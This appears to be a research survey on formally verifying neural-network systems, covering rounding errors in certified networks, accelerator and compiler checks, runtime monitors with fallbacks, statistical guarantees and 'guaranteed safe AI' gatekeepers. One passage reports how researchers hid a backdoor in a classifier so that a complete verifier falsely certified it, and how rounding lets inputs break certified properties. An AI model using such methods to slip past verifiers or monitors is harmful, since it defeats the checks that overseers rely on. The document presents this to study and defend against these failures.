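| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained, more pictures of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

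The last version still usually strayed several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding pictures of a known failure can even make a network worse overall. When the researchers trained the randomly retrained version further, adding pictures of the intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

They consider a failure rate of 14% clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for deployment. Their percentages come from simulated flights and depend on how often each condition appears in the tests. But the tests exposed failures that a proof based on generated images could easily miss. The generator built by Katz and colleagues learned from a single stretch of runway, so a proof about its images could not reveal a problem at an intersection elsewhere.

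### Proving a property of the vision network itself

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, proved a property of an actual vision network for inputs close to particular images, without using a generator or error rates. The network finds 23 keypoints, which are fixed points on a parked aircraft that might mark, for example, its nose or wing tips. A separate program uses these keypoints to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera.

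Earlier methods set a separate limit on the error at each keypoint, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose a program estimates a position by averaging two points, and the average must be accurate to within 1 pixel. Separate limits of 1 pixel per point would guarantee this, but they would also reject errors of 3 and −2, whose average is 0.5. Luo and Liu instead use a joint specification, which limits the combination of errors. They bound the network's possible outputs and use integer programming to search within those bounds for a forbidden combination. If none exists, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bounds are overestimates and may include combinations the network can't produce.

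To represent people and vehicles near the aircraft, they pasted objects into 200 pictures. For each picture, the proof covers the original, the altered copies and all their weighted averages. With one object that didn't overlap the aircraft, the results were:

| Permitted error in position and orientation | Joint proof | Separate proofs | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 metres and 10 degrees | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
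| Half as much | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| A fifth as much | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| A tenth as much | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

*Shares of the pictures whose unaltered version already met the limit. The 20 metres apply in one direction; the limit in the other two is 4 metres.*

When four objects overlapped the aircraft, the joint method succeeded for only 51.6% of the pictures at the loosest limit, although every picture passed the random tests.

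Weighted averages are convenient for a verifier but describe a moving object poorly. Equally averaging a picture of a vehicle on the left and one of the same vehicle on the right produces two half-transparent vehicles, not one vehicle in the middle. The proof therefore covers many pictures that no camera would record, but not most of those a camera would record as the vehicle drove past. The proof also extends only as far as the keypoints. Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert the limits on position and orientation into limits on keypoint errors, and they did not analyse a controller that acts on the result.

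## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. But the computer that runs the network rounds the result of nearly every operation and often stores the weights with fewer bits than in training. A compiler may also rearrange the calculation to suit an accelerator, a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. The proof applies to the running network only if none of these changes breaks the proven property.

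### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation in binary. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 has no exact representation, so the hardware rounds it back to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore give two different results:

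(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0

(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 1

A neuron in a large network may add thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor divides them among many units, which add their shares simultaneously and then combine the partial sums. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways, and rounding can make the results differ.

We can't know exactly what a network computes without knowing the order of every addition, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network's ONNX file doesn't record that order. The software that runs the file may use different algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, or merge neighbouring layers to save time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

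Most verifiers also use floating point, because exact arithmetic would slow them down, so rounding errors can lead them to a false conclusion even about a network that computes exactly. A verifier with no rounding errors would still prove a property only of that exact network, in which the two sums above are equal, and the deployed network could violate the property.

### Failures in certified networks

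In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this can happen with ordinary trained networks. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. They then used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to find images for which it certified local robustness.

Both networks contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights all over an image. Jia and Rinard ran these layers with five implementations from the software library PyTorch and searched for images within the certified distance that received a different label. For each implementation, they tried 32 digits and 32 photographs:

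| Implementation of the convolutional layers | Violations for digits | Violations for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

They found violations in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of those cases.

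Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify only just accepted it, so these figures are not failure rates for normal use. Every successful search had to overcome a lead of at most 0.00032 in the correct label's score. Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two labels have almost equal scores.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones, because its overestimates leave a margin that is usually large enough to cover rounding errors. But CROWN wrongly certified a network they designed specifically to make it fail, and they found violations in all five implementations.

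A dishonest developer could do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues added a hidden backdoor to a digit classifier, so that a small change to an image would make the network give a different label. For the altered network, MIPVerify reported that a permitted change could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%. Such an attack matters most if a regulator or customer relies on a verifier to approve a network someone else built.

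Rounding can also make a verifier report false counterexamples. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some counterexamples from the annual verification competition don't occur when the network runs in floating point.

### Leaving room for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that trying to fix this by verifying a slightly stronger property than necessary guarantees nothing by itself, because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough. An example is proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999.

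The repair would work if someone could prove that each score of the deployed network differs from the exact score by at most δ. The winning label then can't change as long as its exact score leads by more than 2δ. If the exact scores are 5.00 and 4.90, an error of up to 0.04 in each leaves the first at least 4.96 and the second at most 4.94, but an error of 0.06 could make them 4.94 and 4.96.

The controller for the car in a crosswind could have a similar margin. Its contract requires |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25. If a verifier proves that this quantity is below 1 for the exact network, any deployed network whose output stays within 0.25 of the exact network's output also satisfies the contract.

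A verifier can account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds include every result the hardware could produce. Some incomplete verifiers already do this, but their results hold only for the kind of calculation they assume. Switching to the Winograd algorithm, or to an accelerator that uses less precise numbers, can invalidate the proof. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem, but both the verifier and the running network would have to use it, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

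As a simple defence against their own attack, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and the change permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. In an altered network whose backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An inspector could therefore approve the altered network instead of the original.

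The researchers suspect that other numerical attacks are possible. They conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for every detail of the implementation, including the order of operations, and that its result would hold only for that implementation. If the order can vary between runs, the proof has to cover every order the hardware might use.

### Quantised networks and their code

Quantisation replaces a network's real numbers with small integers. With a step of 0.01, for example, 0.37 becomes 37. Integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in its register, so the verifier can match the chip's result bit for bit. Developers often quantise networks anyway to save time, memory and power. Most use 8-bit integers, but some networks use only two or three different values.

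Jia and Rinard describe a related method that still uses floating-point hardware. Suppose the weights and signals are restricted so that every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01, and the hardware's error is at most 0.004. A sum of 0.37 may then come out as anything from 0.366 to 0.374, but rounding to the nearest 0.01 always restores 0.37.

A quantised network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are designed for real numbers. For quantised networks, researchers use integer programming or solvers that treat numbers as strings of bits. They can also turn robustness questions about some two-valued networks into SAT problems. One method in Newcomb and Ochoa's review instead bounds the difference between the quantised network and its original, and that bound can serve as δ.

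The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can analyse C code with its actual number formats and order of operations. But they need the source code of every library the program uses, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that these verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of network code. If a tool translates the program into a Boolean formula, each 32-bit multiplication becomes a circuit with thousands of gates, and a network with a million weights performs at least a million multiplications per run. Automated testing currently works better on network code, although it cannot prove the code correct.

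### Comparing a compiled network with its source

Checking a new hardware design often costs more than everything else in its development, according to *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024). Even so, accelerator designers often don't test their designs on complete networks. *Application-Level Validation of Accelerator Designs Using a Formal Software/Hardware Interface* (Huang, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 79 papers on deep-learning accelerators and found that only 41% evaluated complete, realistic applications. The rest tested single operations or artificial workloads. Running a complete network requires a compiler for the new accelerator, and simulating the accelerator's RTL is too slow for a whole network.

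Their method, 3LA, addresses both problems with an instruction-level abstraction (ILA), which describes each command a device accepts as an instruction. It has four steps:

1. The designer writes an ILA for the accelerator, along with rules that relate operations in the compiler's language to sequences of commands. On FlexASR, an accelerator for language processing, one common type of layer becomes a series of configuration commands followed by a start command.
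2. The compiler searches the network for calculations that match a rule. It also tries equivalent ways of writing each calculation, because different machine-learning frameworks can express the same layer differently.
3. The compiler replaces each match with the corresponding commands, which are reads and writes of the accelerator's registers and memory.
4. A simulator generated from the ILA carries out these commands using the accelerator's own number format, while an ordinary processor runs the rest of the network. The designer can then compare the results with those of the original network.

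The number format matters because small errors in single operations can build up until the whole network gives unacceptable results. HLSCNN, an accelerator for convolutional layers, uses both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When Huang and colleagues ran two complete image classifiers, ResNet-20 and MobileNet-V2, they found that HLSCNN's arithmetic was not accurate enough. They tested changes by editing the ILA, which is much easier than editing the RTL, and HLSCNN's developers were able to correct the design. The study covered three accelerators, and nobody had previously evaluated complete applications on two of them.

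3LA compares simulation results for particular inputs, so it can show that a compiled network still works well on a set of test images, but not that it always agrees with its source. The two may differ because the compiler's rewriting rules include associativity, which allows the kind of regrouping that changed 0 into 1 in the earlier sum. The simulator may also rely on an unverified software library for the accelerator's number format.

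A proof would have to cover both the compiler and the circuit. Melchert (2025), in *Automated Translation Validation of a Compiler*, addresses the compiler with translation validation, which checks each compiled program against its source instead of proving the compiler correct for every possible program. Melchert describes the work as the first to apply this method to the complex process of compiling applications for accelerators.

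Xing, Lu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Processor Modeling and Verification for General Hardware Modules*, explain how to check a circuit against its ILA. For each instruction, a tool generates properties requiring that if the circuit and the ILA start in matching states, they match again when the instruction finishes. An engineer must specify which registers correspond and when to compare them. The researchers verified eight designs this way, including every module of an open-source 8051 microcontroller, and found three bugs.

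None of the eight designs was a neural-network accelerator, and the properties don't cover timing. But researchers had already used ILAs to verify other accelerators, and Huang and colleagues suggest that designers reuse the 3LA model to verify the RTL once it is ready. Without this check, the real circuit could give wrong answers even when the 3LA simulation is correct.

### Simulating the firmware and the circuit together

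Firmware also affects what an accelerator computes, because it cuts large arrays of numbers into blocks that fit the hardware, rearranges the blocks, and reassembles the results. If it misplaces a block, the network's answer may be wrong even though every multiplication was correct.

*FIREBRIDGE* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs an accelerator's production firmware together with its RTL in a standard simulator. The tool can imitate congestion in the memory system, which helps reveal faults that depend on when data arrives. It also makes each round of debugging up to 50 times faster than loading the design onto an FPGA.

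FireBridge only simulates individual runs and proves nothing about other runs, although the paper's full title uses the term "co-verification". For example, it would reveal the packet device's buffer overflow only if the length changed at the wrong moment during a simulated run.

FireBridge also compiles the firmware for the developer's own x86 computer, so it doesn't test the chip's processor or the compiler that will produce the final firmware. But it simulates the circuit at every clock tick, so it includes details that 3LA leaves out.

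### The missing links

No project appears to have joined a safety proof for a whole system to a verified implementation of its network and to verified hardware. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues described the connection between a verified network and its running implementation as desirable but not yet established. For the car in a crosswind, a complete argument would need at least these links:

| What someone has to prove | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
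|---|---|---|
| Any controller that satisfies the contract keeps the car on the road | The crosswind theorem, proved in four proof assistants | Nothing, within its model of the car |
| The exact network satisfies the contract | Marabou, which can produce certificates | A check of those certificates by the proof assistant |
| The deployed network's output stays close enough to the exact output | Verifiers that round their bounds outwards | A bound for the library and number format in use |
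| The compiled commands compute the deployed network | Translation validation by Melchert; tests with 3LA | A proof that connects the commands to the verified network |
| The firmware sends the right commands and data | The Ethernet driver written in Pancake | A similar proof for an accelerator's firmware |
| The accelerator carries out its commands correctly | Checks of circuits against ILAs | A proof for the chosen accelerator, using the same ILA as the compiler |
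| The processor runs the firmware correctly | The proof for CHERIoT-Ibex | A proof for the chosen processor, using the same ISA as the firmware proof |

Connecting these proofs would also require tracking numerical errors. The theorems in the CakeML stack combine without loss of accuracy, but a network's implementation may be allowed to differ slightly from the exact network, and each approximation reduces the margin.

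In the crosswind example, the errors from quantisation, rounding and the accelerator's number format would together have to fit within the margin of 0.25. The proofs therefore have to express these errors in the same units and cover the same range of inputs. For an image classifier, the margin differs from image to image, and near the boundary between two labels it can be smaller than any fixed error bound.

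## What can be guaranteed when the learned component itself cannot be verified?

Every proof in that chain, from the contract down to the accelerator, concerns a network small enough for a tool such as Marabou to verify. Pedestrian detectors and language models are usually far too large, and nobody can fully specify what they should do. Engineers can still limit what such a component can make a machine do.

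### A monitor and a fallback

Under runtime assurance, the network only proposes actions. A monitor checks each proposal and either passes it on or replaces it with an action from a fallback controller. The monitor and the fallback are simple enough to verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the proposer works, so the proposer could even be a human pilot. Developers can therefore retrain the network without redoing any proofs, whereas the contract for the car in a crosswind needs a new network proof each time.

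The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches control from a high-performance controller to a safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system is running.

The monitor can't wait until something has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore works with a smaller set S of states, which has to meet three conditions:

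1. No state in S is itself a failure.
2. From any state in S, the fallback keeps the system in S.
3. The monitor permits an action only if the system will be in S at the next check and cannot fail before then.

If the system starts in S, it never leaves S from one check to the next, whatever the network outputs, so S is an inductive invariant.

### A braking monitor

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and its monitor runs every 0.5 seconds. S contains every state in which the car could stop before reaching the obstacle, so at speed v the distance d must be at least v²/(2 × 5). At the current speed, that is 10 m.

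If the monitor lets the network accelerate, it can't intervene for half a second. In the worst case:

- The car covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m at its present speed.
- Accelerating adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m.
- The car is then travelling at 11 m/s and needs 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m to stop.

The monitor therefore permits acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m away. After half a second, at least 12.1 m remain, which is exactly the stopping distance at 11 m/s, so the car is still in S. If the monitor brakes instead, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, and the car stays in S as well. For a check every T seconds, acceleration up to a and braking b, the general condition is

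d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

This proof doesn't depend on the network, so the car would still stop in time even if the network had billions of weights or output random actions.

The monitor can make the ride uncomfortable, though. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the obstacle is 17 m away and the network proposes accelerating, the monitor brakes. Half a second later the car is at 7.5 m/s with 12.625 m left. Accelerating now requires only 11.225 m, so the monitor allows it, but half a second after that it has to brake again. Hobbs and colleagues call this repeated switching chatter. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Another is to change the network's proposal as little as possible, for example by letting the car hold its speed, which is safe at 10 m/s if the obstacle is at least 15 m away.

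#### A wrong distance

The calculation assumes that the monitor has the correct distance. Suppose it reads 17.35 m but the obstacle is 15.35 m away. The monitor permits acceleration, and half a second later the car is travelling at 11 m/s with 10.1 m left instead of the 12.1 m it needs to stop. Even if it brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The car was in S when the monitor took its reading, but the wrong distance made the monitor permit an action that took the car out of S.

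If engineers know that the reading is never more than 2 m too long, they can require 19.35 m and the proof holds again. A fixed margin doesn't help if a camera misses a pedestrian altogether, because the monitor then has no obstacle to measure. Running several copies of the detector doesn't help either, since identical networks miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, notes that such shared faults are common in learned components. This is a reason to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A radar that cannot tell a pedestrian from a lamp post may still be good enough for a monitor that only has to detect that something is there.

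The guarantee also depends on the other numbers. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 15.1 m to stop from 11 m/s, three metres more than the monitor allowed.

### Fallbacks without a formula

A car's stopping distance has a simple formula, but there usually isn't one for the set of states from which a fallback can keep an aircraft safe. Instead, the monitor can run a simulation before permitting an action. It predicts the state the action would lead to, runs the fallback from there in a model, and checks that the aircraft reaches a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulation is more sensitive to errors in the model. A computer also checks only a finite number of points along the predicted path, so a strict proof has to rule out safety violations between them.

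*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks to remove the need for a verified fallback controller. The fallback must supply a complete sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks the network's next command together with that sequence. If the check fails, the system carries out the rest of the last sequence that passed. A bad sequence from the fallback can therefore make the system cautious but not unsafe, so the fallback can also be a neural network. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

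A system with many learned components may need many monitors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from its contract, so that the monitors together maintain the whole system's properties.

### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is particularly risky on a real machine because the learner has to try actions to find out how good they are. Developers can penalise dangerous actions, but a penalty works only after the learner has made the mistake, and a large enough reward may outweigh it. A shield instead blocks any action that would make a violation unavoidable. It can do this during training, after deployment or both.

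For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute the shield automatically. Consider a cart on a track of six cells. At each step it speeds up by one, keeps its speed or slows down by one, and then moves that many cells. It must never run off the end. The program starts with every state in which the cart is on the track and repeatedly removes those from which every action leads off the track or to a state already removed:

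- In cell 6 at speed 2, the cart can slow only to speed 1, which takes it to cell 7. The program removes this state in the first round.
- In cell 4 at speed 3, slowing down leads to cell 6 at speed 2. The program has just removed that state, and every other action overshoots, so it removes this one in the second round.

When a round removes nothing, every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state. The shield permits only such actions. In cell 3 at speed 2, for example, it blocks speeding up but lets the learner choose between keeping its speed and slowing down.

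*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites shields that enforce rules about sequences of events as well as single states. The method needs a model of how actions change the state, and it has the same state explosion problem as model checking. Like a barrier certificate, a shield doesn't ensure progress, so the learner may leave the cart parked in cell 1.

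### Evidence from flight

The strongest operational evidence comes from a system that supervises human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

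The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the second may be more recent. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

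These counts are good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a proposer that has failed completely. They don't give a failure rate, because they leave out how often the system should have intervened and didn't.

Almost none of the developers' requirements for the system follow from the condition that defines S. Their first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions came third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system also must not interfere with landings or aerial refuelling, and a faulty navigation sensor must not make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull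 towards the ground.

#### A filter that shares control

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler kind of monitor on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails doesn't switch between two controllers but mixes their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback

Guardrails sets λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant and h is a safety margin computed by simulating the fallback, a level 180-degree turn. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. Singletary and colleagues cite a theorem that this mixture of pilot and fallback commands keeps the modelled aircraft in the safe set if the fallback alone would.

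The aircraft flew 14 test scenarios in five flights in September 2024. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted area and a g-force range of 0.2 to 4 g. Pilots tried to break these limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and the permitted area, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

The guardrails kept the commanded g-force within the limit, but the real aircraft overshot the command and slightly exceeded the limit. The model assumes that the aircraft approaches the command smoothly. It also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, which is fair if a small overshoot is acceptable, but a strict reading of the limit would count it as a violation. They suggest a larger margin or a better model of the actuators.

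#### Learned controllers

There is less evidence for monitors that supervise learned controllers. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used laboratory quadrotors in place of spacecraft, with a neural controller and a safety filter. In some experiments, the filter or the controller received measurements from the real quadrotor, which exposed it to real disturbances.

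*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports results for a learned drone controller with and without a shield, whose rules made the drone, for instance, back away from obstacles or fly more carefully when it could not see. On one mission, the controller succeeded in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and in 19 or 20 with it. This large improvement suggests that a monitor need not reduce performance if the unshielded controller is poor. But mission success is not the same as safety, and the drone still failed almost half the time with the shield.

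### What regulators ask for

Commercial aviation requires far more evidence than a few dozen flights can provide. Hobbs and colleagues explain that developers must show that the most serious failures are "extremely improbable", occurring no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They regard runtime assurance as a near-term route to certification because the monitor and the fallback are conventional software, so engineers can apply established methods to them instead of to the network. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for limiting the behaviour of complex aircraft functions in this way. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers should still have some confidence in the component that the monitor supervises.

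Regulators are also developing rules for the learned component itself. *GURU* (2026) summarises guidance issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024 and 2026 and by the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2024, and a joint standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still preparing. Under the guidance and the standard, learned components go through a controlled development process with independent verification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more restrictive and expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

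Older safety standards mostly address malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in that sense, because it computes the function it learned. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings. But in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues complain that current standards offer only high-level principles and leave developers to work out concrete methods.

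### Must the guarantee be statistical?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the only provable guarantee anyone can achieve for a learned system is a statistical one. Their argument has three parts. The system works in an open environment that nobody can fully describe. The networks are too large for exact verification. And failures of neural networks are so easy to find that engineers cannot hope for a perfect one, whereas careful developers of small conventional programs sometimes can. They therefore propose guarantees of the form

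P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

In words, we can be more than 1 − δ confident that the error rate is at most ε.

Testing alone can't supply the evidence that aviation requires, however good the network is. If a detector's true error rate is ε, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n test images drawn independently from the conditions it will meet is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, this probability must be below 5% when ε is 1%, which takes 299 images without a mistake. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation requires about three billion hours of flight without a failure, or 340,000 years.

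Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to reach an acceptable error rate by itself, so they add a monitor. Since the network has no specification, the monitor relies on past examples:

1. Record the values inside the network for many inputs, and note which answers were right.
2. Group similar values and draw a box around each group.
3. During operation, accept an answer if the values fall in a box of correct answers, and reject it if they fall in a box of wrong ones.

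The next step is to estimate statistically both the error rate inside each box and how reliably the monitor can place a future input in a box. Both estimates matter because a monitor that rejected every input would be safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so they have outlined a method rather than obtained a guarantee for a real system. They also acknowledge that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never occur.

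Their argument is convincing for perception, where no formula defines the right answer, but it does not apply to all learned systems. The proof for the crosswind controller covers every input its contract allows. The braking monitor gives a similar guarantee for a controller of any size, provided the measured distance and the braking force are right. Only the evidence for those two assumptions has to be statistical. Perception contracts also combine a proof with statistical evidence for its assumptions.

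This division can also make a low overall failure rate easier to achieve. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous action in a million. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a billion hours. But fog that impairs the network's camera may also impair the monitor's sensor, and the true rate could be far higher. When failures may be correlated, Bensalem and colleagues recommend estimating the error for the current input instead of using a single average for the component.

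### Foundation models as planners

A foundation model such as a large language model can turn a spoken request into a plan for a robot. In a research agenda from October 2026, Zheng and 13 colleagues argue against trying to verify such a model as a whole. They think verifying a general-purpose model is technically remote, and that for many tasks it is hard even to specify what should be verified. They would instead verify the parts of the system that have explicit specifications, and treat everything the model produces as a proposal.

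Suppose someone tells a delivery drone to "land near the red tent", and a language model answers with coordinates. A conventional program can check that the drone has enough battery to reach them, that the route avoids forbidden airspace, and that the map shows no obstacle at the landing site. If a check fails, the program returns the reason and the model tries again. During the flight, a Simplex monitor can still make the drone hover or abort. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the model interprets the request but can move the drone only as far as the checks allow.

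These checks rely on the map and cannot establish that the coordinates belong to the red tent. Zheng and colleagues call such a description a symbolic world model, and warn that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of it, all later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. They propose that each entry carry its uncertainty, its origin and the conditions under which it is valid, so that a monitor can react when the evidence becomes too weak. Testing can suggest how much uncertainty should trigger the fallback, but they stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

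The same approach applies to models that write specifications. A tool called TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result, and generates driving tests from it. The check catches malformed rules, but a well-formed rule may still omit an exception in the original law.

Zheng and colleagues order future work by how easily a result can be checked, not by how capable the model is. Researchers would start with tasks that have a clear test of correctness, such as translating code or verifying a small guardrail program. They would then combine these results across whole systems, next seek certification for machines with monitors and fallbacks, and only later try to verify foundation models directly. When developers replace a model, they should have to renew only the evidence that depended on it. The plan's order is sensible, but Zheng and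 colleagues report no system that has gone through it.

Early systems follow parts of the pattern. *GURU* places a rules engine between learned agents and validated conventional programs, such as a solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) connects language models to a drone through a safety layer. The paper's statistics all come from simulated flights. The real flights took place in a netted cage with a human pilot ready to take over, and the developers present them only as demonstrations.

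### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from drones to powerful AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
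- A **verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model is the equations for speed and distance, its specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle, and its certificate is the short proof that the car stays in S. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic and no such equations are available yet.

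The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple was appointed to direct. The plan in 2024 was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to produce models and proofs, and test the results on tasks such as running an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" built this way would check the actions of a more capable AI system before they took effect, much as a Simplex monitor checks a controller.

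The main dispute is about the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee what happens in a model but not in the physical world. Dickson adds that accurate predictions also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, he argues that the biology is too complicated to model and too detailed to measure.

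The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can include uncertainty about the physical world, and the verifier may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. The model also doesn't have to predict everything. The braking monitor, for example, works without predicting what the network will propose, because it is designed to handle the worst proposal. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the fallback when they diverge.

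This reply works for machines whose worst case is limited and which can switch to a safe state. A car can stop, a drone can land and a power plant can shut down. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for an AI system that gives advice on biology or persuades people, because its effects depend on what its users do next. Planning for the worst its users might do would rule out almost every answer, and the system can't take back an answer it has already given.

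Specifying what to guarantee is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues observe that even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone states the circumstances and the exceptions. Nobody has a formal definition of "cause no serious harm to people". Developers can instead specify a narrow set of forbidden outcomes for a single task, such as a grid frequency outside its permitted range, but the guarantee then covers only those outcomes in that task.

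Recent progress has weakened the objection about scale more than any other. A verifier that checks proposed actions never has to analyse the weights of the model that proposed them. AI agents have also made long proofs much easier to write, as the xv6 project found, but world models and specifications have not become easier to judge in the same way. If an AI system writes a world model with thousands of equations, a proof checker can confirm what follows from them, but people still have to take measurements to find out whether the equations describe the real grid.
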